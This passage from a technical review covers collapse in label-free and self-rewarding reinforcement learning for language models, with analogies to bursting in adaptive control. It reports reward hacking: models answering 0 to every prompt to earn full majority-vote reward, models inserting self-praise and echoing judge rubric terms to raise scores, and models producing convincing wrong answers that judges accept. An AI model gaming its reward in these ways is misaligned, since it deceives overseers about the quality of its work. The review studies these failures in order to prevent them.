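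The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as with correct labels, peaked at around 400 to 600 steps, and then fell sharply, while accuracy with correct labels kept improving. At the same point, the self-reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The model had seen fewer than 10,000 problems by then and was still on its first pass through the data, so repeated training on the same problems cannot explain the fall.

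The training objective included a fixed KL anchor, but its coefficient of only 0.001 was too small to constrain the policy much.

He et al. found the same pattern in Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five different rewards. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples. These settings affected when accuracy fell, but nearly every run eventually got worse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

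Rewarding the product of token probabilities produced very short answers, because each added token lowers the product. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, while a hundred such tokens have a product of about 0.00003. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetition, because a model can lower the average by adding predictable text. If 100 tokens have an entropy of 1 each and the model adds 900 repeated tokens with almost none, the average drops to about 0.1.

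Training with majority voting or self-certainty deteriorated more slowly in these experiments. But Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that self-certainty made accuracy collapse in every setting they tried. Even a mathematics-specialised model that stayed stable under majority voting collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. The results may differ because He and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each reward.

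### One answer to every prompt

The voting objective allows accuracy to fall almost to zero, which sharpening does not explain. The expected reward on a prompt is the probability that a sample matches the majority answer, so it is at most 1. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model that answers 0 to every prompt always earns this maximum. A model that always answers correctly earns the same reward, so the objective does not favor it. Answering 0 may be much easier to learn, especially if the problems are hard.

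Rahman and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. The model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All the samples agreed, so each received the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example in which a model trained by majority vote correctly added 109 and 33 to get 142, then answered 0.

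These models could still do the calculations, so their final answers understated their ability. In the runs by Shafayat and colleagues, the text before the answer also broke down into an essentially random string of tokens, followed by nearly the same final answer regardless of the question. This is an extreme case of the language drift that can occur when only the answer is rewarded.

Runs like these must violate the theorem's assumption that each problem keeps its initial majority answer, because 0 cannot have led the vote on every problem at the start. A plausible explanation is that the model uses the same weights for every problem, so rewarding 0 where it already wins the vote could raise its probability on other problems until it wins there too. This is an inference, since none of these studies traced the spread from problem to problem.

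### The starting model and the size of the dataset

How long a training run remains stable depends heavily on the starting model. He et al. tracked *reward accuracy*, the share of samples whose reward matched the reward a correct label would have given. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell almost to zero by step 200, but for a related model already fine-tuned on reasoning examples, it stayed above 80% throughout. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and a fine-tuned version of it lasted longer.

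Rahman and colleagues modified a single model, because comparing existing models cannot show which difference matters. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems, with either full reasoning or final solutions only. Majority-vote training then produced substantial gains only in the version fine-tuned on full reasoning. Extra pre-training on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text made those gains larger. The researchers had kept only reasoning that reached a correct answer, so the fine-tuning data already relied on external evidence before majority-vote training began.

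He et al. propose testing a model by how long it trains before failing. They define the *collapse step* as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from later training with correct labels. With settings chosen to speed up failure, measuring the collapse step for all seven took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training them on labels.

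The evidence for this predictor is promising but limited. In the fast version of the test, three models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted at least 112, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups. He and colleagues define reward accuracy by comparing the vote with the correct answer, so the test requires known answers to at least some of the problems, although they say it needs no correct labels.

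Small datasets appear to be safer. He et al. trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. They suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. Shafayat et al. offer a simpler explanation for the stability they saw when training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024: the samples for each problem soon agree, and the training signal disappears. This works somewhat like a dead zone in a control system, stopping the learning before the model finds an answer that earns a reward on every prompt.

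But small datasets do not always prevent collapse. Wang and colleagues trained five models on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, and two of them collapsed under all four methods compared. Those two models started at only 0.8% and 0.3% accuracy, so almost all of their majority answers were probably wrong. In one run, agreement among the samples rose towards 100% while almost all the pseudo-labels remained incorrect. The models had very little accuracy to lose on these problems, but the run shows that agreement can rise without any learning.

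He and colleagues call the eventual fall inevitable. Their own stable runs suggest this is too strong, although a 600-step run cannot rule out a later failure. The experiments also used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they do not show how long a much stronger model would last.

### When wrong votes still help

If sharpening were the whole story, training on a wrong majority could only do harm. Several experiments show otherwise.

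He et al. selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the vote. After 100 steps of training, none of the pseudo-labels was correct. But accuracy rose on AIME 2024 and on AMC, an easier competition.

They also trained models on single problems, using the average log-probability as the reward. In 22 of 25 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it already favoured, right or wrong. Two models switched to the right answer and one to a wrong one. In a further test, training on any one of six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers still corrected the model on two other problems. But those were the two problems on which this reward had already led to the right answer, so they were not a neutral test of transfer.

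Rahman and colleagues ran larger experiments, in which they took 2,048 training problems with correct labels and replaced some of the labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when 70% of the labels were wrong. Llama models got worse results once half the labels were wrong, and so did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are probably rare in Qwen's pre-training data. Llama models received nearly the same training reward on mathematics however many labels were wrong, which suggests that they were memorising the labels.

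These labels stayed fixed during training, and at least 30% of them were right in the 70% condition. A self-grading loop offers neither advantage. The result shows that some models tolerate wrong labels, but it does not show that a loop that keeps producing them will remain stable.

Part of the benefit may come from learning the output format rather than from better reasoning. A model rewarded for a wrong answer can still learn to finish its solution and put the answer where the grading program reads it. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes early gains to this kind of learning. The results of Zhang and colleagues are consistent with it. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 26% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before training and 83% after training on an entropy reward alone. The model seems unlikely to have learned that much mathematics from its own confidence. Better formatting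 could explain why wrong votes help at first and why the benefit runs out.

### More samples and more cautious updates

The simplest repair is to collect more votes, which steadies the vote but does not correct a wrong majority. Wang and colleagues give a bound for problems with two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a sample is correct and $m$ the number of samples. The probability $V$ that the sampled majority differs from the model's true majority satisfies

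$$V \le \exp\!\big(-2m(\rho - \tfrac12)^2\big).$$

The pseudo-label is wrong with probability $V$ if the model's true majority answer is right, and with probability $1 - V$ if that answer is wrong. Extra samples shrink $V$ in both cases, so they make the label more likely to be wrong when the true majority is wrong. If $\rho = 0.4$, the correct answer wins the vote about 12% of the time with 33 samples but only about 2% of the time with 101. More samples thus leave fewer lucky votes that might move the model to the right answer.

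As expected, drawing more samples helped in one study and hurt in another. Wang and colleagues found that it gave steadier improvement on AMC, where their mathematics model's majority answer was often correct. He and colleagues found that increasing the number of samples to 32 made the collapse happen earlier.

Wang and colleagues' method makes smaller updates when the vote is close. It also stores a problem's solutions once all samples agree, and trains on them again if a later vote disagrees. Across 30 combinations of model and test set, training collapsed in 11 with an entropy reward, 3 with majority voting and 2 with their method. The method adds no external evidence, and it still treats a large majority as reliable when the answer is wrong. Storing a unanimous wrong answer could make it harder to correct.

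### Fixed labels, paraphrases and slow teachers

Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem and kept those labels for the whole run. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as ordinary voting. Fixed labels add no outside information, but they remove the reward for answering 0 to everything, since 0 now earns a reward only where the stored label is 0. However, mistakes in the labels are never corrected during the run.

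Training only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems also prevented the fall for three passes through the data. This worked even when Shafayat and colleagues chose the problems without correct labels, by how strongly the model's samples agreed. This selection probably excluded many problems where the model's most common answer was wrong.

Zhang and colleagues changed how the labels are produced. In their first method, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, paraphrases each question. The majority answer to the paraphrase serves as the label for the original question, and the majority answer to the original serves as the label for the paraphrase. An answer that depends on the exact wording is therefore less likely to earn a reward. Their second method takes the labels from a slowly changing teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the model's past weights. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base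 after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

| Source of the reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2% | 26.2% | 21.1% |
| Self-certainty | 68.4% | 44.8% | 35.4% |
| Entropy | 76.6% | 82.8% | 43.4% |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% | 40.8% |
| Vote across paraphrases | 73.8% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Slow teacher | 77.8% | 91.9% | 48.5% |
| Paraphrases and slow teacher | 79.2% | 90.5% | 49.0% |
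| Correct labels | 83.6% | 85.1% | 52.9% |

Voting across paraphrases was stable on a set of 7,500 easier problems but collapsed on DAPO. The collapse is unsurprising, because a model that answers 0 to both versions of every question still earns the full reward. The paraphrases add a little external evidence about what a question means, but none about its answer. They may help mainly as extra training questions. Trained on the easier set, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 89.8% on GSM8K with ordinary voting, 93.5% when the paraphrases were added as further questions, and 93.7% when each version supplied the other's label.

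The slow teacher remained stable on both datasets in runs of roughly 300 steps. Plain majority voting collapsed within that period, so the teacher delayed collapse. However, it adds no external evidence, and if the model drifted towards one answer for long enough, the teacher would eventually drift too. The best-tuned voting runs by He and colleagues lasted about 1,000 steps before they failed, so 300 steps are too few to show that the teacher prevents collapse.

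The teacher's schedule may offer more lasting protection. The teacher takes 1% of its weights from the current model at each step at the start of a run, but only about 0.01% by the end, so the labels are nearly fixed when a run of planned length finishes. Updating the teacher still helped. After training on DAPO, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 94.0% on GSM8K with the updated teacher and 88.4% with one that never changed.

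### Checking the votes with code

Liao and colleagues give extra votes to solutions whose answers match the output of a model-written program. This code check brings external evidence into every round.

Giving verified samples more weight can reverse a wrong majority. Suppose again that 40% of samples give the wrong answer and 35% the correct one, and that the check passes half of the correct samples and a fifth of the wrong ones. If verified samples count double, the correct answer's weight is $0.35 \times 1.5 = 0.525$ and the wrong answer's is $0.40 \times 1.2 = 0.48$. Training then makes the correct answer more probable, and so more likely to win the next vote. On MATH-500, the check added about 2 points over plain voting on the three harder levels and only 0.2 on the two easier ones, where the majority was usually already right. Differences of this size are within the normal variation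 between runs.

Checking a solution by running a program is only as reliable as the program. An interpreter reliably catches arithmetic slips, but if a solution sets up the wrong equation and the program copies it, the wrong answer passes. Giving verified samples extra votes can then reinforce the mistake.

Even with the check, a model can also still earn the full reward by answering 0 to every problem. A program might correctly compute 68.4 grams and so fail to confirm the answer 0, but a sample that fails the check keeps its single vote. If all the samples answer 0, that answer wins and each sample earns the full reward. The check can keep a model away from this state while some samples still give a correct answer that passes, but it cannot bring the model back once they all answer 0. A stricter rule that gave no reward when no sample passed the check would remove the incentive, but it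 would also discard many correct answers to problems for which the verifier could not write a working program.

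## Models that judge their own answers in writing

A model can judge its own answers in writing by reading a prompt and a response, explaining how good the response is, and ending with a score. This method can grade essays and advice, which voting cannot. Unlike voting, it can also favour an answer that the model rarely gives, so in principle it could correct a mistake that most of the samples share. Whether it does depends on what kinds of errors the model makes when judging, and whether those errors grow as it trains.

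### Self-rewarding on Llama 2 70B

Yuan and colleagues introduced the method in January 2024 with Llama 2 70B, a Meta model that is now several generations old. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model evaluate answers that people had already ranked, and kept the evaluations whose scores agreed with the human ranking. Each round of self-rewarding then had five steps:

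1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each response out of 5, with a short justification. It does this three times, and the program averages the scores.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair. If the scores are equal, the program drops the pair.
5. Preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these pairs, and the result is the model for the next round.

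The paper reports three iterations, but the first is the model before any self-rewarding, so the experiment covers only two rounds of the loop.

| Measure | Before self-rewarding | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
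| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The win rate and the length of the answers both doubled, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and favoured the later models.

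The scores in the last three rows, which measure whether answers are correct, all fell slightly. Yuan and colleagues suggest this happened because their training prompts had little to do with these tasks. The judging prompt may also have contributed, since it awards a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none explicitly for correctness.

Most of the model's improvement as a judge came before the loop began, when training on human-ranked examples raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%. The loop added only three points. This gain was measured on a fixed set of answers written by people, so it doesn't show how well the final model judged its own answers, which had become more than twice as long.

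### Judging the judgements, and checking them for consistency

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tests a method that trains the judge as well. The model writes several judgements of the same response, compares them in pairs, and trains on its preferred judgements as well as its preferred responses. To limit length, the method pairs the shortest of the high-scoring responses, as the winner, with the longest of the low-scoring ones, as the loser. Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% after four rounds. Self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%, so most of the gain did not depend on judging the judgements.

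The extra layer of judging also drifted. After one round of training, the model preferred the judgement that gave the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. When two judgements gave the same score, it chose the first one 88% of the time, up from 48%. The judge's average score for a fixed model's responses rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5.

The rise in the judge's scores looks like parameter drift in a direction that the data do not constrain. Preference pairs depend on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score does not change the pairs at first. But the scale stops at 5, and as scores approach that limit, the differences shrink and the judge becomes less able to tell good responses from bad ones. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports this loss of discrimination and limits judge training to the first two rounds.

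*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) used models with about 7 billion parameters, which were poor at grading answers in writing. Training on their written scores lowered performance starting in the first round. The main experiments therefore instead scored each response by the log of the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the starting model.

CREAM has the current model and the previous round's model each rank five responses to every prompt. Let $C$ be the average share of response pairs that both models put in the same order. The training loss is

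$$C\,\mathcal{L}(y^+, y^-) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}(y^-, y^+),$$

where $\mathcal{L}(y^+, y^-)$ is the usual DPO loss for preferring $y^+$ to $y^-$. This loss is smallest when the model prefers $y^+$ with probability $C$. If the two rankings agree no more often than chance, $C$ is 0.5 and the model learns no preference.

Plain self-rewarding lowered Llama 2's average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 49.4% to 48.0% after one round and 40.1% after two. CREAM ended at 50.5%. Adding a KL-style penalty to plain self-rewarding gave 48.1%, which avoided most of the drop but did not improve on the original model. Llama 3 started at 80.2% and ended at 80.7% with plain self-rewarding and 83.4% with CREAM.

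Consistent rankings can still be wrong, though, because successive versions of a model share most of their weights and probably most of their errors. In the Llama 3 runs, $C$ rose to 0.92 by the last round, although Wang and colleagues put the accuracy of the rankings at no more than about 70%. CREAM therefore came to treat its labels as much more reliable than they were.

### What the 2026 theory guarantees

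The case for more rounds has some theoretical support. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses a simplified loop in which the reward for a response is its log-probability, $r_t(y) = \log \pi_t(y)$, and each round's model is the reference for the next. By the same standard result as in the voting example, the exact update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1 + 1/\tau}.$$

The exact update never changes which response is most likely. With $\tau = 1$, each round squares the odds between any two responses. Suppose a wrong response has a probability of 0.40 and the correct one 0.35, with the rest spread thinly over many others. The wrong response is 1.14 times as likely as the correct one at first, 1.31 times after one round and 8.5 times after four, when it has about 89% of the probability.

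Actual training estimates this update from $n$ samples, which is difficult if the model spreads its probability widely. The paper measures the difficulty by the *policy condition number*,

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's own most probable response to prompt $x$. If that response always has a probability of one half, $\kappa$ is 2. If it is 100 tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.9, $\kappa$ is about 38,000.

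The first theorem concerns a single round. For some hard problems, whatever the algorithm,

$$\Pr_x\!\left[\pi_1(y_1^*(x) \mid x) \le \tfrac12\right] \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training can choose from and $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. If $\kappa_0$ is about as large as $n$, one round leaves the model unsure of its own best response on a fixed share of prompts.

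The second theorem covers $T$ rounds. Let $F_T$ be the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. For any small $\delta$, with high probability,

$$F_T \lesssim \frac{S + R_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}, \qquad R_T = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}.$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives to its top response on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that response and the runner-up. The term $S$ persists however many rounds are run, and $R_T$ measures the influence of the starting model.

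The paper describes two stages. In the first, the condition number shrinks geometrically towards a fixed point, so a poor start matters less each round. In the second, the remaining error depends mainly on the number of samples and falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $n = 10{,}000$, $c = 0.25$ and $\kappa_0 = 38{,}000$, for example, $S$ is 2, while $R_T$ is about 195 after one round, 27 after two, 3.8 after three and 0.5 after four.

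But the paper's definition of $c$ rules out this example. The minimum includes the starting model, so every top response starts with a probability of at least $c$, and $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. Therefore $R_T$ is never larger than $S$, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. If $c$ covered only later rounds, the fading could be much stronger, but the theorem would assume that the model becomes confident, which is much of what it is meant to explain.

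The guarantee also concerns the model's confidence in its favourite response, not whether that response is correct. A model that is certain of a wrong answer to every question satisfies it perfectly, as does one that answers 0 to every prompt, which has the best possible condition number, 1. The paper presents the result as a safeguard against model collapse, yet a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one response per prompt has lost most of its variety. Voting and confidence rewards also produce this sharpening. A written judge can avoid it only if it scores correct answers above the ones the model already favours.

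### What written judges get wrong

One obstacle is that a model can grade its own work leniently. The judges in *Verification Mirage* did this even though they weren't told who had written each answer, so they were probably responding to something in the content or style.

Models that judge their own answers can also favour long ones. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* compared the fourth round of ordinary self-rewarding with and without length control. Strong control cut the average answer from 2,063 to 1,806 characters. GPT-4 then preferred the model's answers 32.0% of the time instead of 36.1%, although the win rate corrected for length rose from 34.7% to 35.8%. When a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model chose the training pairs, the first round did not improve the length-corrected win rate, possibly because that model also favoured long answers. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in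 Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may accept wrong answers that are excessively long, but does not measure the effect.

Training can also make wrong answers more convincing without making them longer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about school mathematics and measured correctness with an exact check of the final answers, which was not used in judging or training. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. The newly accepted errors were neatly laid out and shorter on average than the earlier ones, but their arithmetic was wrong.

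Zhou then had other models judge the same answers. The table gives the share of wrong answers each judge accepted, and the ratio $A/B$ from the odds rule (the acceptance rate for correct answers divided by the rate for wrong ones).

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | $A/B$, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% | 1.48 | 1.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 1.56 | 1.14 |
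| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 1.27 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 1.66 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44% | 55% | 1.71 | 1.16 |

All the ratios fell towards 1, so the errors misled more than one model. When the three judges were used together as the training reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three, and the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

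These models had to answer without reasoning first, which kept their accuracy artificially low. When they could reason, they got 76% to 88% of the problems right, and the judge's pass rate exceeded their true accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the pass rate was slightly below the true accuracy. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so the danger is greatest on problems near the limit of a model's ability. Whether the inflation appears also depends on chance. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, it appeared in three of five runs.

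The most effective repair was to make the judge write its own answer before using the candidate answer. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer, and 1.2% when it had to commit to an answer first. In a separate training run, the judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer, and it accepted no wrong answers throughout. The model's accuracy barely changed, so this method prevented the inflation but didn't teach the model much.

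The judge in these tests could solve 93% of the problems, far more than the policy it judged. A loop in which both roles use the model's full ability would not have this advantage, because the answers that most need correcting would come from problems the judge also gets wrong. In a programming test, committing first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse. The method also needs a final answer that a program can match, which removes one of the main reasons for using a written judge.

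### Self-praise

A model trained on scores from a language model can learn to praise itself in its answers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models from Alibaba's Qwen team that predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. During reinforcement learning, a language model scored each prediction for qualities such as factual accuracy and realism. The model being trained learned to add self-praise such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. The paper does not report how much this raised the scores. It also does not state that the judge was a copy of the model being trained, so this is an example of a weakness in written judging more than of a self-grading loop.

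For some of the training data, the Qwen team added a rule-based program that tests the prediction and returns a pass or fail, which no wording can influence. They combined the judge's score and this check in a ratio of 9 to 1. They also told the judge to assess predictable content by exact match, and removed the policy's reasoning before the judge saw the prediction.

If the ratio is a weighting of the two scores, the check reduces the incentive for self-praise but may not remove it. Both scores have a maximum of 25. Praise that adds one point out of five on every quality raises the judge's score by 5, or 4.5 after weighting. Failing the check lowers the weighted total by 2.5, so the policy would still gain 2 points even when it fails. The exact-match rule may therefore have done much to prevent self-praise, but *Qwen-AgentWorld* does not separate its effect from that of the check.

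### When the judge changes too

In self-rewarding, training changes how the model judges as well as how it answers. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm the change in judging does. They had GPT-5 assess Llama-3.1-8B's answers to safety-related prompts and tracked how often Llama's own verdicts on its current answers agreed with GPT-5's.

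At the start, GPT-5 approved 89.9% of the model's answers, and the model's own verdicts agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. Three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding raised GPT-5's approval to 92.2%. The researchers then reversed some of the verdicts that had agreed with GPT-5's. When they reversed 5% of these, approval rose by only 0.3 points over three rounds. When they reversed 15%, agreement started at 72.1% and approval fell by 13.3 points.

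The key comparison was between a judge that trained along with the model and a frozen copy of the judge. In the 15% condition, the first training update was the same in both versions and lowered approval by only about half a point. Over the next two rounds, approval fell by a further 12.8 points with the training judge but by 0.1 with the frozen one, so nearly all the harm came from feedback through the judge. Luo and colleagues ran the counterpart experiment, in which a frozen copy wrote the text. The result also fits Rad and colleagues' finding that noisy grades from a fixed grader mostly slow learning, provided the grader still favours correct answers.

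The level of agreement at which training becomes harmful depends on the model and the task, so 80% is not a general safety threshold. Agreement alone is also a flawed measure, since a judge that approved everything would have agreed with GPT-5 on 89.9% of the first answers, more than Llama-3.1-8B did. Zhu and colleagues' smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, deteriorated without any deliberate corruption. The share of its answers that GPT-5 approved fell from 88.6% to 45.4%, and its agreement with GPT-5 as a judge fell from 71.8% to 44.4%. The final approval and agreement rates are almost equal, as they would be if the model had come to approve nearly everything.

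As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues halved the part of each update that would have changed the judge's verdicts on 16 fixed answers. The smallest model ended at 84.4% approval instead of 45.4%, and the three larger models ended at most 0.3 points lower than with ordinary training.

### Models of a plant and the controllers they were fitted under

Freezing the judge solves only part of the problem, because the answers still change. Control engineers had a similar problem when they alternated between fitting a model of a plant and using it to redesign the controller, as Brian Anderson describes in his 2005 review, *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and Their Resolution*. A model that fits the plant well under one controller may be badly wrong under another, so a large redesign can make the plant unstable even though the new controller works perfectly on the model.

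A small example shows how. Suppose that an error $x$ stays constant unless the controller corrects it, and that each correction takes effect one round late:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_{t-1}.$$

An engineer who overlooks the delay uses the model $x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t$. At $k = 0.1$ the model predicts that each round multiplies the error by 0.90. The true factor settles at about 0.89, so the engineer has little reason to doubt the model. The model also predicts that $k = 1$ is best because it would remove the error in one round. On the real plant, $k = 1$ makes the error cycle indefinitely through 5, 5, 0, −5, −5, 0, and $k = 1.2$ makes it grow. An engineer who moves only to $k = 0.2$ finds a factor of 0.72, where the model predicted 0.80. The plant is still stable, and the mismatch shows that the model needs refitting before the next change.

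In a self-rewarding loop, the judge corresponds to the model and the policy to the controller, though this correspondence is an inference. A developer who validates the judge on last round's answers knows how it performs near last round's policy. Training then moves the policy in whatever direction the judge rewards, including any in which the judge is wrong. Zhou measured this effect directly. A frozen copy of Qwen3-8B, used as the judge, accepted 44% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 93% afterwards.

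If the judge is fixed, the size of the change in the policy limits how inaccurate an earlier validation can become. Training that moves the policy by a KL divergence of $D$ changes the probability of any outcome by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ (Pinsker's inequality). In the earlier example, the model has 40% accuracy and its grader accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, so 24% of all answers are wrong but accepted. With $D = 0.02$, that share can rise to at most 34%. But the bound is useless once $D$ reaches 2, and long answers can easily exceed that. A 500-token answer whose distribution moves by 0.01 per token has moved by 5 in total, so for most written answers the developer has to measure the judge again.

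The most important quantities to re-measure each round are $A$ and $B$, separately, using new answers from the current policy and labels from outside the loop. Only wrong answers help estimate $B$. If the policy is right 90% of the time, about 1,000 answers must be labelled to find 100 wrong ones, and a sample of 100 gives $B$ only to within about 10 percentage points.

Keeping the previous judge and answers also helps a developer diagnose failures. If the old judge also fails on the new answers, the policy has shifted toward answers the judge was already bad at grading, and smaller updates or a different kind of check may help. If the old judge still works but the new one fails, training has damaged the judge, and the developer can go back to the old one. Average length, average score and the share of tied scores require no labels, so a developer can track them continuously. In the experiments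 on Llama 2 70B and Llama-3-8B, length and average score changed a lot within two rounds, while the headline results were still improving.

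## Bursting and sudden collapse after a long improvement

Tracking answer length and average score can catch some kinds of drift early, but other failures give much less warning. Control engineers use the term *bursting* when a system behaves well for a long time and then suddenly has a large, temporary instability. Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, linked it to data that are not informative enough. Language models in training can also improve for many steps and then lose most of their accuracy within a few, though it is unclear whether the cause is the same.

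### A burst in a simple controller

Anderson's example is a plant with input $u$ and output $y$:

$$y' + c\,y = b\,u.$$

The engineer wants the output to approach a constant target $r$ at a rate $d$, the design bandwidth, so that $y' = -d(y-r)$. Since $b$ and $c$ are unknown, the controller uses estimates $\hat b$ and $\hat c$ to choose its input:

$$u = \frac{(\hat c - d)\,y + d\,r}{\hat b}.$$

Once the output has settled, $y' = 0$ and the data fix only the ratio $b/c$. If the estimates have the right ratio, putting this input into the true plant gives

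$$(y-r)' = -\frac{b\,d}{\hat b}\,(y-r).$$

The factor $-bd/\hat b$ is the *closed-loop pole*. Deviations from the target die out if it is negative and grow if it is positive.

Let $b = c = 1$, $d = 5$ and $r = 1$, so that $y$ and $u$ both settle at 1. The estimates $\hat b = \hat c = 1$ and $\hat b = \hat c = -0.1$ both fit these data perfectly, because both pairs predict no change. But the pole is −5 with the first pair and +50 with the second.

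Noise can therefore slowly move the estimates from one pair towards the other. $\hat b$ has to pass through zero on the way, where the formula for $u$ is undefined, although an estimator that updates in steps can jump past that point. A real controller may well fail before $\hat b$ reaches zero, because at $\hat b = 0.01$ the pole is already −500, and a loop that fast tolerates almost no delay.

With $\hat b = -0.1$, the output stays at 1 only until something disturbs it. A deviation of 0.001 then grows to about 22 within 0.2 time units. The plant alone takes about one time unit to respond. The controller's model, however, predicts that the deviation will shrink at the designed rate of 5.

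This large prediction error also ends the burst. For a deviation $\delta$, the controller applies $u = 1 + 51\delta$ and the output changes at the rate $50\delta$. With $b = c$ known from the resting data, the plant equation gives $50\delta = 50b\delta$, so a single reading is enough to show that $b = 1$. The estimates return close to the true values, the pole becomes negative again and the output settles. The data are then as uninformative as before, and the drift can start again.

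España and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, mapped this cycle for a discrete plant with a constant disturbance $v$. If the target is zero, their system is

$$y_{t+1} = -\psi_t\, y_t + v, \qquad \psi_{t+1} = \frac{\psi_t + v\,y_t}{1+y_t^2},$$

where $\psi$ is the amount by which the controller's gain exceeds its ideal value. Suppose that $v = 0.1$ and that $\psi$ starts at zero. Over about 230 rounds $\psi$ climbs to 1, and over the same period the output error falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Beyond 1, every round reverses and enlarges any deviation, and the output explodes. A large output then corrects the gain almost at once. If $y$ reaches 3, for instance, one update cuts $\psi$ from 1.5 to less than 0.2, after which the output shrinks and the slow climb begins again.

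With a disturbance of 0.01, the quiet stage lasts about 23,000 rounds instead of 230, so a test of a few thousand rounds would not reveal the problem. A constant positive target $r$ can prevent the cycle, because $\psi$ then moves toward $v/r$. But $v/r$ is below 1 only if the target $r$ is larger than the disturbance $v$, the same threshold as in the earlier drift example, so bursts can still occur if the persistent excitation is too weak.

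### Why a small disturbance can cause a large burst

One might hope that smaller disturbances would at least produce smaller bursts. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved that in the worst case they do not. The setting is an estimator that learns a parameter $\theta^*$ from data $y = w^\top\theta^* + v$, where the disturbance $v$ never exceeds $\delta$. Let $W$ be the largest size of the regressor $w$, and let $M$ be the set of parameter values that the engineer allows. For any $\delta > 0$, however small, there are signals for which the prediction error $e$ keeps returning to

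$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} |e(t)| = W \max_{\theta \in M} |\theta - \theta^*| + \delta.$$

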